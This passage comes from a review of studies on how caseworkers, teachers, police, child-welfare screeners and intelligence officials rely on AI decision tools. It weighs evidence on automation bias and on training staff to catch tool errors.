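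West Point could test the researchers' explanation fairly easily by teaching the AI course to a randomly chosen half of one year's cadets in the autumn and to the rest in the spring, and giving everyone the aircraft task in between.

### Dutch citizens and civil servants

Participants in the aircraft experiments had a picture and an opinion, while those in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) had a tool's output and evidence that contradicted it. Acting as members of a Dutch school board, they chose which of three teachers would lose her job at the end of a trial year. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score out of 10 that predicted her future performance.

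The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, and in some versions she had the best. Participants therefore had to choose between the score and the evaluation. All participants read that the scores were 95% accurate, but some read that a machine learning algorithm had produced them and the others read that consultants had.

In the first study, 605 citizens dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher about equally often whichever source they had read about. So did 904 citizens in the second study and 1,345 civil servants in the third. Citizens were a reasonable choice because lay people can sit on Dutch school boards. The first study alone could have missed a modest effect, since the researchers planned it to detect a rise from 30% to about 39% in the share who followed the score. This is less of a concern because the two larger studies found the same result.

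Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no automation bias, but they test for it by comparing deference to an algorithm with deference to a human expert. Suppose 40% of participants dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher whether the score came from an algorithm or an expert, and only 10% would have dismissed her without seeing a score. The score would have led many participants to dismiss her, yet the study would still find no automation bias. The researchers chose this comparison deliberately, arguing that earlier experiments, which compared an algorithm's advice with no advice, could not show whether people were responding to the algorithm or would have responded to any professional's numbers.

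The scenario also had no right answer. A participant who believed that the scores were 95% accurate had a decent reason to prefer them to a few lines of opinion. The studies are therefore good evidence that the word "algorithm" adds little to a score's influence, but they do not show whether people gave the score too much weight.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

The second and third studies also tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In some versions, the teacher with the lowest score came from an ethnic minority. Citizens were more likely to follow the score when it matched the stereotype, about equally for algorithms and human experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a similar pattern in experiments by Green and Chen, who asked laypeople to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Participants followed an algorithm more closely when it rated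 a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made them more aware of discrimination shortly before the survey. This is plausible, but the researchers had not surveyed civil servants before the scandal. Civil servants may always have differed from other citizens, or they may have taken more care not to appear prejudiced in a survey about public decisions.

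Selective adherence, as the researchers call this habit, would be easy to miss in a benefits office. An officer who overrides 10% of flags might override 15% of those on one group and 5% on another. Her overall rate would look ordinary, and a general warning about over-reliance might lead her to override even more flags on the group she already favours. Her supervisor could look for this by rechecking a sample of her decisions on each group. A difference in override rates alone would not show prejudice, since the tool may be wrong more often about one group.

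### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers on questions much closer to their own work. The caseworkers came from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles and help people apply for food assistance, while government staff decide the claims. Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment.

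A control group of 31 caseworkers answered the questions on their own, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each one. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance so they could set the share that were right, from 53% for some caseworkers to 100% for others. Caseworkers with suggestions got 70% of the questions right on average, compared with 49% in the control group.

To measure the harm from wrong advice, the researchers looked at the 35 questions for which they had both right and wrong suggestions. These were harder than average. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the share of suggestions that would have to be right for caseworkers to do as well with the chatbot as without it.

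| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All 35** | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |
| **Easy (4)** | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| **Medium (11)** | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| **Hard (20)** | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer without help. On hard questions, caseworkers had less accuracy to lose and more to gain from correct suggestions. A mediocre chatbot can therefore raise a caseworker's average score while making her worse at questions she already knew how to answer. The break-even figure of 81% is rough because it is based on only four easy questions, but it suggests that departments should check a tool's accuracy on routine questions separately.

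The software company Nava has built a real chatbot for this work. It answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% of a set of them that the researchers asked in open-ended form, as a caseworker would. That should be accurate enough to help with hard questions. The overall figures do not show how often it answers easy questions correctly, so it is unclear whether it would help with those.

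The caseworkers also often rejected correct suggestions. Even those whose chatbot was at least 96% accurate scored 76%. On the 35 questions, caseworkers gave a wrong answer 27% of the time after a correct suggestion (*o* in the earlier formula) and a correct answer 18.5% of the time after a wrong one (*d*). With a chatbot that was wrong 15% of the time, their final error rate would be about 35%, so, like the physicians in Pakistan, they would make fewer errors if they copied its answers.

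The caseworkers struggled mainly to tell the chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and how often they agreed with the chatbot did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Years of experience were only weakly related to their scores.

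The researchers asked the caseworkers not to use search engines or other tools. At work, caseworkers who doubted a suggestion could look up the rule, so the experiment probably overstates how often wrong advice would reach a client. It could also understate how often this happens, because busy caseworkers may not look. More than a third of participants failed a check that they were reading the instructions carefully, but excluding them gave similar results. Gosciak and colleagues suggest showing the relevant passage of the rules with each suggestion and are testing whether this improves accuracy. Caseworkers could then check the suggestion against the rules, provided that the passage was the right one.

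### Teachers and harsh marks

A larger experiment shows that professionals can leave an error in place even when the evidence against it is on the same page. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. The proposed mark was too harsh for some teachers, who saw work that deserved an 8, and too lenient for others, who saw work that deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the mark came from a colleague, and told the rest that it came from an AI.

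The researchers measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the mark of 5 unchanged would be three points off.

| Proposed mark | Average error when it came from a colleague | Average error when it came from an AI | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Too harsh** | 1.4 points | 1.6 points | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| **Too lenient** | 1.9 points | 1.8 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

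Goulas and colleagues report that the error after a harsh mark was 22% larger when the mark came from an AI than when it came from a colleague, an increase of 0.30 points over 1.4. This effect is small on a ten-point scale, and much smaller than the errors that teachers left in place whoever had proposed the mark. The interval for lenient marks is wide enough to include an effect of the same size, although the researchers report a significant difference between harsh and lenient marks when they analyse them together.

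If the same asymmetry exists in benefits work, officers would be less likely to correct a wrongful refusal by a tool than one by a colleague, but equally likely to correct a wrongful payment by either. This would harm claimants, because more wrongful refusals would go uncorrected.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the result mainly to how able and responsible the teachers thought the AI was. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the result itself. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so some may have been justifying their choices. They also rated the human marker as more able than the AI in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it more competent.

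The experiment also gives some support to Horowitz and Kahn's concern about slight knowledge. The AI label made a clear difference to harsh marks among teachers who rated their technological literacy highly, but not among those who rated it lower. This does not show that the two groups differed, and the researchers advise caution about such comparisons. Still, a department should not assume that its most technically confident staff need the least practice at catching errors.

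### Why the results differ

The studies seem to contradict one another partly because they made different comparisons.

| Study | Participants | Main comparison | Evidence against wrong advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Horowitz and Kahn** | 9,000 adults | More and less background in AI | A picture, sometimes partly hidden | Most reliance at moderate background |
| ***What is Human in Judgment?*** | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | Cadets and public | A picture and a guide | Cadets followed wrong advice about half as often |
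| **Alon-Barkat and Busuioc** | 1,509 citizens and 1,345 civil servants | Algorithm and human expert | A written evaluation beside the score | No significant difference |
| **Gosciak and colleagues** | 125 caseworkers | Wrong suggestion and no suggestion | Only what they remembered | Accuracy of 18.5% against 38% |
| **Goulas and colleagues** | 1,339 teachers | AI and human colleague | A list of correct answers | Teachers corrected harsh marks less if they came from an AI |

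Gosciak and colleagues found that wrong advice clearly made people's answers worse, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that advice did not have more influence if it came from an algorithm. These findings are compatible, since the same person can be misled by wrong advice without giving algorithms extra weight. They also fit the experiment that Sánchez cites, in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it came from an AI or a human expert.

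The other comparisons between AI and human sources are mixed. Cadets changed their answers about as often for an analyst as for an AI, and so did the matched group of young people. In the full survey of 9,000, people preferred a human adviser who had extensive training, but preferred an AI if both were still in training. The teachers deferred more to the AI, but only on harsh marks. The experiments give little reason to expect officials to defer to a tool simply because it is an AI. A department worried about wrong decisions would learn more from comparing staff who have the tool with staff who don't.

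The studies also differed in the evidence available to participants. The Dutch researchers put the contrary evidence beside the score, so participants did not have to notice a possible error or find something to check it against. Caseworkers in Los Angeles had to remember the rule. This could explain some of the difference in results, but people do not always correct an error when the evidence is in front of them. Greek teachers could have worked out the fair mark by counting correct answers, but when a colleague had marked too harshly, they still left about half of the error in place on average.

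People who can do a task well alone should be harder to mislead, which may be why the cadets did better than the public. But wrong suggestions still misled the caseworkers despite their skill, and their accuracy on easy questions fell from 75% to 30%. Officials are also not necessarily skilled at the task they are tested on. The Dutch civil servants worked in many policy areas and judged teachers in a hypothetical school, whereas the teachers and caseworkers did something like their normal work.

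If a recent scandal made the Dutch civil servants more careful when they were surveyed, the effect might fade as they forget the scandal. A department that tests its staff just after a well-publicised failure should repeat the test a year later before concluding that they no longer need training.

None of the researchers varied the stakes. No real teacher lost her job, no aircraft was in danger, and each Greek teacher who finished the survey earned 50 cents for a charity. Higher stakes might make officials more careful, or more deferential to the tool if they feared blame for overriding it.

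## Field studies of tools in daily use

Unlike participants in an experiment, officials at work make decisions that affect real people and may have to account to a supervisor for a bad result. Field studies can therefore reveal influences on officials that have little to do with how well they understand a tool, as happened in a group of Swiss employment offices.

### Unemployment predictions in Fribourg

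In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) analyse an experiment by the public employment service of the canton of Fribourg. The service temporarily used a model that predicted how many days each newly registered job seeker would take to find work. It wanted caseworkers to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment early and give them more support.

After the first meeting, the caseworker answered questions about the job seeker, such as their motivation and salary expectations, and estimated how long they would be unemployed. The model then made a prediction, which the system showed to the caseworker in a randomly chosen half of cases. The analysis covers 3,183 people who registered between October 2013 and February 2014, and their 86 caseworkers. Every caseworker saw predictions for some cases and not for others, so differences between caseworkers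 cannot explain the results.

The table, calculated from the published estimates, shows what changed when caseworkers saw the prediction.

| Predicted time unemployed | Caseworker's own later estimate | Second meeting within 30 days | In work within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up to 90 days** | 24 days shorter | +5.9 points | +6.6 points |
| **91 to 180 days** | 6 days shorter | −1.1 points | −0.8 points |
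| **Over 180 days** | 3 days longer | −1.5 points | −0.7 points |

Caseworkers' estimates moved modestly towards the predictions. These figures are the least certain in the table, because caseworkers gave both estimates for only 37% of job seekers. They also gave the second estimate about three months after the first, when they had seen how the job search was going.

Caseworkers held more early meetings with people predicted to have short spells of unemployment, but not with those predicted to have long ones, whom the programme was meant to help. National guidelines instead recommended meeting at least every two months with people who could easily find work, and every month with those at high risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers did not noticeably change how many applications they required, how often they imposed sanctions or whom they sent on programmes.

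The shift was not clearly harmful. Job seekers with short predictions found work sooner, with no sign of lower earnings, and the other groups did about as well as before. But the service had not intended the shift, and a quiz on the tool would not have revealed the problem. A caseworker could understand that the model predicted someone would find work within 90 days and still not know, or not want to do, what the programme required. The paper describes the September 2013 training only as a reminder of the pilot's importance. Participation rose afterwards, but caseworkers also needed to know which people to see sooner and why.

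Arni and Körtner think that caseworkers were trying to avoid blame. Supervisors monitor how long people stay unemployed and discuss results with staff. If someone with a prediction of 60 days is still unemployed after 200, the caseworker can no longer easily claim that it was a difficult case. She therefore has a reason to concentrate on people with short predictions, especially if she also thinks they can find work quickly. When both she and the model expected 90 days or less, the chance of an early second meeting rose by about 13 points. It did not change when the model expected this but she expected 91 to 180 days. (It rose by six points when she expected more than 180, which fits the theory less well, though the estimate is imprecise.)

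The researchers developed this theory to explain their results, and the experiment did not vary whether supervisors could see the predictions. Caseworkers may instead have thought that an extra meeting helps most when someone is nearly ready to start work. Arni and Körtner doubt this, because caseworkers who saw no prediction did not favour the people they expected to find work quickly. But a caseworker who is unsure of her own estimate might act on it only when the prediction matches it. A course could teach her who benefits most from extra meetings, but if she fears blame, her managers would have to promise not to judge her against the predictions.

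The model's predictions were also very poor. They explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates. When the model predicted that one person would be out of work 100 days longer than another, the actual difference averaged only about four days. A caseworker who followed the programme faithfully would have given extra help to people chosen almost at random. The model had performed better on the data its developers used to build it, so senior officials needed to see how it performed on new cases before they asked staff to act on its predictions.

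### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Researchers had a rare chance to see whether staff follow wrong outputs in real cases when a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, malfunctioned. Call screeners at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to send for investigation. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's administrative records. The tool labels the highest-risk cases "mandatory" for investigation, but staff can close them with a supervisor's approval.

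*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied decisions up to December 2017. During this period, the tool's live database queries sometimes wrongly returned zeros, so it calculated some scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. Most of the displayed scores were still close to the correct ones. A re-analysis with the same main title (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the county discovered the fault some time after launch. The 2020 paper does not explain how the county found it, but suggests that screeners might have detected it if the tool had displayed the information behind each score, which implies that they had not.

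The screeners nevertheless corrected many of the individual errors. When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. The screeners still paid some attention to the tool, because their decisions had changed when it arrived. According to Fogliato and colleagues, the share of the highest-risk cases that screeners sent for investigation rose from 65% to 77%, while the share of other cases fell from 61% to 49%.

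The evidence on false "mandatory" labels is weaker. Staff sent 66% of all labelled cases for investigation, but only 57% of the wrongly labelled ones, which suggests that they followed wrong labels less often than right ones. But the re-analysis includes only 41 wrongly labelled cases, so the true rate for these cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 70%.

Fogliato and colleagues also compared these 41 cases with unlabelled ones of similar risk. Fewer of the investigations in labelled cases ended in services, which hints that the label led staff to investigate families who did not need it. Staff may therefore follow wrong labels too often, even if they follow them less often than correct ones. The need for a supervisor's approval may have contributed. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants rejected fewer figures when rejecting one took extra work.

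The fault was unusually easy for screeners to correct because they could still see the family's real records in the county's database and had heard the caller's account. Many had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed. An error caused by a misleading pattern in the records themselves would be much harder to spot. The fault also did not affect cases at random, so cases scored too low may have looked more worrying for other reasons.

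Giving staff discretion can also make decisions worse. In the 2023 working paper *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The two studies measure different things, but a department should not assume from the Allegheny results that its own staff's overrides improve decisions.

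### What the screeners had been told

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, watched and interviewed nine of the county's call screeners and four supervisors about five years after the tool's launch. Staff described receiving basic training years earlier in how to run the tool and view the score. Few could remember anyone telling them which information the tool used or how much weight each item had, and one screener asked the interviewer how it worked.

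The county had deliberately told staff little about the tool. Its officials and the tool's designers reasonably feared that staff who knew the details would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. But the county had published much of the same information online, and staff experimented anyway. They bet on what a score would be before running the tool. Some calculated a score with and without a particular family member to see how much that person's records affected it. Staff often became good at predicting scores, though some scores still surprised them.

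Someone can predict a score without knowing when it is wrong. Staff mostly decided whether to override a score by looking for facts the tool lacked. In one case, they believed that a high score came mainly from the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative. Screeners also thought some families scored highly because separated parents kept reporting each other. These are the staff's own accounts, and the interviews do not establish whether their decisions were right.

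Screeners also had to decide how a correct score should affect their response to a call. The tool predicts events over the following months, such as a child's removal from home, while staff were often looking for immediate danger. A high score could be a good prediction without justifying an investigation that day. As in Fribourg, staff needed guidance on using the prediction as well as an explanation of it.

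The county could have told screeners what the tool could not take into account, such as a relative's visit or the motives behind a report, without revealing the weights, which would have left little to manipulate. It could also have told them that the score depended on counts of past contact with public services, which might have helped someone notice the false zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that if those counts were displayed beside the score, screeners might stop checking the original records.

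Four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool, so Bainbridge's concern about later recruits applies here. Many of the staff who corrected the wrong scores in 2016 and 2017 had previously worked without the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether newer staff would do as well. If not, the county would need to train recruits to read the records for themselves, perhaps by having them handle practice calls without a score.

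The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection* presents the tool as an example of human-centred design and says that agency leadership contributed to its successful deployment. Leaders may well have supported the tool, but they evidently didn't explain it to the people who used it. The issue extends beyond one county. In 2026, the US government's Child Welfare Information Gateway listed staff understanding of AI tools and over-reliance on their outputs among the concerns about using AI in child welfare.

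### Domestic violence ratings in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to rate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes an officer answering 35 yes-or-no questions about a case, such as whether the attacker used a weapon. VioGén adds up the answers using fixed weights, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The officer then chooses protection to match the resulting risk level. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) describes protection ranging from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button or a guard at the woman's home.

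Officers can raise VioGén's risk rating if they think the risk is higher, but AlgorithmWatch, citing a 2014 study, reports that they kept it in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure and concludes that police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. Eticas audited the system from outside, after the Spanish government did not accept its offer of a free internal audit. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that Eticas had limited data. It also reports criticism that the researchers who evaluated VioGén, with fairly positive results, worked on it with the government.

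Like any override rate, the 95% cannot show on its own whether officers defer too much. Here the officer also influences the rating before she sees it, because she answers the questions. Whether a man has shown controlling behaviour is partly a matter of judgement, and an officer who thinks a woman is in danger may be more inclined to say he has. The override rate would not capture this influence, and assessing it would require comparing officers' answers with the evidence in a sample of files.

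Some of the ratings that police kept were disastrously wrong. The Star describes Lobna Hemid, whose neighbours had heard her screams as her husband beat her. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and her husband later killed her. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports another woman's death three weeks after she had wanted to change her locks. These cases don't show how often such errors happen, but they suggest that officers should practise recognising signs of danger that a low or medium rating does not reflect, and raising the rating when they see them.

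VioGén is still in use in a revised version, VioGén 2. The Spanish Ministry of the Interior lists a seminar in Valencia to familiarise police with the new version's features and its protocol for assessing and managing risk. It also lists training for national and local police on an instruction issued in 2025. These entries do not show how the revision changed the rating, or whether officers practise on cases where the rating is wrong. The 95% figure from 2014 may no longer apply.

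Lack of training can also stop officers from using a tool. Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025) reports that Spain's National Police abandoned VeriPol, which they had used to detect false reports of violent robbery. A police station in Vigo had used it since 2018 but later could not because its officers lacked training. A University of Valencia report also criticised the lack of a protocol and of information on how police trained officers to use the tool.

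Better training would not have fixed VeriPol's problems. The university's report criticised VeriPol for assuming that 57% of violent robbery reports are false, and for using a sample of just over a thousand reports when Spain records about 60,000 such robberies a year. In 2022, police analysed 3,762 reports with VeriPol and judged 511 (about 14%) false. They may have missed some false reports, but an officer who had learned the 57% figure would have started out suspecting most victims of lying.

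### Why the effect of training stays hidden

None of these studies compared trained staff with similar untrained staff. Most of the findings are also old, and some of the tools have changed since.

| Tool | Date of the main evidence | Known training | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fribourg's unemployment model** | 2013–14 | A session stressing the pilot's importance | Temporary pilot, now over |
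| **Allegheny Family Screening Tool** | 2016–17 for the wrong scores, about 2021 for the interviews | Basic instruction in running the tool and viewing the score | In use at the time of the interviews. The county added types of allegation to the model in 2018 |
| **VioGén** | 2014 for the 95% figure | Seminars on the revised version | In use as VioGén 2 |
| **VeriPol** | 2022 for the number of reports | Little information, and none available at one station when needed | Abandoned by March 2025 |

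Fribourg's method of showing a caseworker predictions for half of her cases would not work for testing a course, because the service could not train her for only half of them. It would have had to compare 43 trained caseworkers with 43 untrained ones, and differences between the individuals in each group would have mattered much more. Colleagues also share what they learn. Allegheny's screeners worked in an open office and discussed puzzling scores, so training some of them would probably have influenced the rest. A large agency could avoid this by training whole offices at different times, in a random order, and comparing those that had taken the course with those still waiting for it.

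Judging whether a course worked also requires knowing which decisions were right. In Allegheny, investigators visited only the families whose cases the screeners had sent on. If a screener wrongly closed a case, the county might learn of the mistake only if someone called again. An office could therefore appear to improve after a course because its staff had started to investigate only the most obvious cases.

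Acting on a prediction can also change whether it comes true. If VioGén rates a woman's risk as high, police guard her home, and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong or the guard may have prevented an attack. In Fribourg, people who were predicted to be unemployed for a short time got more meetings and found work sooner, so acting on the predictions helped make them come true.

An agency can solve part of this problem by having experienced staff review a random sample of files, including closed cases, without seeing the tool's output or the original decision. The reviewers will sometimes be wrong, and they cannot know what a caller said if nobody wrote it down. But the agency would learn whether its trained staff agreed with the reviewers more often than untrained staff did, and whether the difference was greatest in cases where the tool and the reviewers disagreed.

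## Interviews and exercises with senior officials

Call screeners and police officers see a tool's output directly, but a minister deciding how to respond to a hostile state is more likely to read an assessment in which an analyst has already interpreted the output and combined it with other evidence. To catch an error, she may have to ask about something the assessment does not mention.

### An exercise on election security

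Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, examined how senior British officials handle such advice. They did the study for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, commissioned it with the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which provides assessments for the prime minister and the National Security Council.

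Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a hypothetical threat to an election. The officials received assessments based on the output of a machine learning classifier. Both the classifier and its output were fictitious, though technically plausible.

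The officials' knowledge of AI varied widely. Those with technical expertise led the conversation, which left the others out of parts of it. One participant who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". In a real meeting, this could lead to a worse decision even if the technical people were right about the classifier, because a quieter colleague might know more about how voters or a foreign government would react. A chair could reduce the problem by asking everyone to write down a provisional decision before the discussion starts.

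Participants scrutinised the AI-based intelligence much more than officials usually scrutinise other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with a model whose workings they could not interpret, and they wanted corroborating evidence from other sources. A minority asked for details of the model's training, evaluation and past use. The group thought AI could justify opening an investigation but was not enough on its own for high-stakes action.

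The participants were cautious about intelligence from AI, as a benefits officer should be about a fraud flag, but this could also be algorithm aversion, since human informants make mistakes too. The researchers did not give a second group the same intelligence from a human source, so the exercise cannot show how much of the caution was about AI. They also acknowledge that participants may have behaved differently because they knew they were being observed.

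Participants generally trusted AI more to detect events than to explain their causes. This is a sensible rough rule, because an analyst can often check an event against other records. But some causal claims are worded like reports of events. "A foreign intelligence service runs this account" sounds like something a classifier has detected, although it is an inference about who is behind the account. An official who relied on the wording would trust this claim too much.

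### Reducing uncertainty to one rating

One interviewee thought a report had gone wrong if it required any skill to interpret. Hughes and colleagues therefore propose that analysts simplify the technical information in stages:

1. The analyst starts with several measures, such as error rates at different settings, and with information about where the model and its training data came from.
2. She reduces these to two: the model's accuracy and the consistency of its past performance.
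3. She combines the two into a single "statistical confidence" rating.
4. She uses this rating to help choose the standard terms in which British intelligence assessments express uncertainty.

In *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who leads on standards for British analysts, defines "likely" as a probability of roughly 55% to 75% and "highly likely" as roughly 80% to 90%. Analysts also rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, depending on how sound its basis is.

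An invented example shows what a minister would no longer see. Suppose 10,000 social media accounts are spreading a false rumour about polling stations, and a foreign state runs 500 of them. Analysts have one of two classifiers to find those 500.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreign-run accounts flagged, out of 500** | 470 | 230 |
| **Genuine accounts wrongly flagged, out of 9,500** | 270 | 30 |
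| **Share of flags that are right** | 64% | 88% |
| **Share of all accounts classified correctly** | 97% | 97% |

The two classifiers are equally accurate if "accuracy" means the share of all accounts classified correctly. If they have also been equally consistent at past elections, they will get the same statistical confidence rating. With either one, the minister might read, "It is highly likely that a foreign state is spreading this rumour (moderate confidence)."

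That sentence leaves out little that the minister needs to judge whether a foreign state is involved, because both classifiers flag far more accounts than their usual false alarms could explain. But if she then wants to ask social media companies to remove the flagged accounts, 270 of the 740 accounts removed would belong to genuine users with classifier A, compared with 30 of 260 with classifier B. If she instead wants to tell the public how big the campaign is, classifier B is the worse choice, because it misses more than half of the foreign accounts. She can't take these differences into account if she sees only the rating.

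She also would not learn that 97% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, since a classifier that never flagged anything would be correct for 95% of the accounts. A good past record can mislead her too. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of machine learning models got worse over time as the data changed. A classifier that worked well at three elections might fail at the fourth if the campaign used a new language or new methods.

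The framework already has a place for the missing information. Under PHIA's guidance, analysts support each confidence rating by stating where the remaining uncertainty comes from and how it affects the assessment. For classifier A, they could write that more than a third of the flagged accounts probably belong to genuine users. But analysts must know what the minister might do with the assessment to see that this statement is needed. Rating the classifier separately for each decision it informs would be safer than giving it a single overall rating.

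Caveats in intelligence assessments were being lost on the way to ministers long before analysts had AI tools. Hughes and colleagues cite the Butler Review of 2004, which found that key judgements in British assessments before the Iraq war did not properly reflect the limitations of the underlying intelligence.

### Briefings, annexes and accreditation

The study recommends basic briefings for senior decision-makers on how AI works and how the government checks it. These might have helped the participant who felt unable to decide. Some officials may need help with statistics more than with AI. According to the study, the Covid-19 Inquiry heard that Boris Johnson had struggled with statistics and graphs as prime minister. But a basic briefing would not give the minister in the example the figures she needs about one classifier, and most of the competences listed for senior decision-makers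 in the earlier table are just as specific.

Expert briefings just before a major decision look more useful, since the expert could provide those figures when the minister needs them. Participants in the exercise considered a technical expert in the room essential. Under the proposal, however, the briefings would be optional, and officials who overestimate their understanding may be the most likely to skip them. The briefings would also come so late that there might be no time to gather other evidence if the expert revealed that nobody had tested the classifier on the language of the campaign. An expert, preferably one who did not help build the tool, should therefore question the analysts while they are still writing the assessment.

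Hughes and colleagues suggest that these briefings may become unnecessary as decision-makers grow more comfortable with AI. Comfort is a poor reason to stop them, because people can become comfortable with a tool by not noticing its errors. It would be better to stop only when officials can spot faulty assessments in a test without an expert's help.

The researchers also propose layered reports, with a summary that anyone can understand and technical details available on request. This suits a group with mixed expertise, but only a minority of participants in the exercise asked for more technical detail. A minister who does not know that two classifiers with the same accuracy can make opposite errors has no reason to ask for the details, so the summary should include anything that could change her decision.

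Finally, the study recommends a formal accreditation programme. Systems would have to meet minimum standards for robustness, security and transparency, and have a record of their biases. Each intelligence organisation would then decide whether a system suited a particular problem. This second check matters because a classifier that works on English posts may fail on Arabic ones.

Accreditation would spare ministers much of the technical work, but they might treat it as evidence that a particular output is right, just as a claim of extensive testing made the West Point cadets more willing to change their answers. The certificate should at least state what data the system was tested on and when the approval expires.

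Advisers on the use of force also need practice at challenging assessments. A department could set up a red team, a group that argues against the analysts' conclusions, and run war games in which the AI's advice is sometimes wrong. The red team would need access to the underlying data and enough independence to criticise senior colleagues. It would also need leaders who act on bad news, which training cannot guarantee. Officials behind Australia's Robodebt scheme and managers responsible for the Post Office's Horizon software persisted despite warnings.

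### Building trust and improving judgement

Hughes and colleagues recommend training for decision-makers "to build their trust" in assessments that use AI. The main aim of their exercise was to find out how much technical detail officials need before they trust such intelligence. The researchers did not measure whether participants made good decisions, or whether any of the proposed briefings would improve their decisions.

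More trust can lead to better decisions if officials start out too wary. Suppose they receive 100 assessments, of which 90 are sound and 10 are faulty. Before a briefing, they act on 54 of the sound ones and 3 of the faulty ones. Afterwards, they act on 72 of the sound ones and 5 of the faulty ones.

| | Sound assessments ignored | Faulty assessments acted on | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the briefing** | 36 | 3 | 39 |
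| **After the briefing** | 18 | 5 | 23 |

After the briefing, the officials make far fewer mistakes overall, but they are hardly any better at telling sound assessments from faulty ones, and they act on two more faulty assessments than before. If either of those two leads to military action, the briefing may have done more harm than good.

A future exercise could measure judgement directly. Each official, working alone, would read ten short assessments and give a decision and any questions on each. Five of the assessments would contain a serious fault that a good question would reveal. Sixteen officials would make 160 decisions, 80 of them on faulty assessments. If half of the officials, chosen at random, had an expert briefing first, researchers could see whether it helped them find the faults. An exercise this small would detect only a large improvement, but it would be more informative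 than asking officials how confident they felt.

### American officers' trust in AI

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) also studied trust, surveying officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. These colleges train the officers from whom the military will choose its generals and admirals. Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army used a new AI-enabled technology. The scenarios varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's precision, how much control people had over it, how many civilians died and who regulated it. The officers rated their trust in the technology after each scenario on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

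| Feature of the scenario | Higher average trust | Lower average trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Precision** | 0.70 at the maximum level | 0.59 at the moderate level |
| **Control** | 0.68 when people and AI shared it | 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous |

Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, which fell to an average of 0.47 when deaths were highest. Whether allies or adversaries used the same technology made no clear difference.

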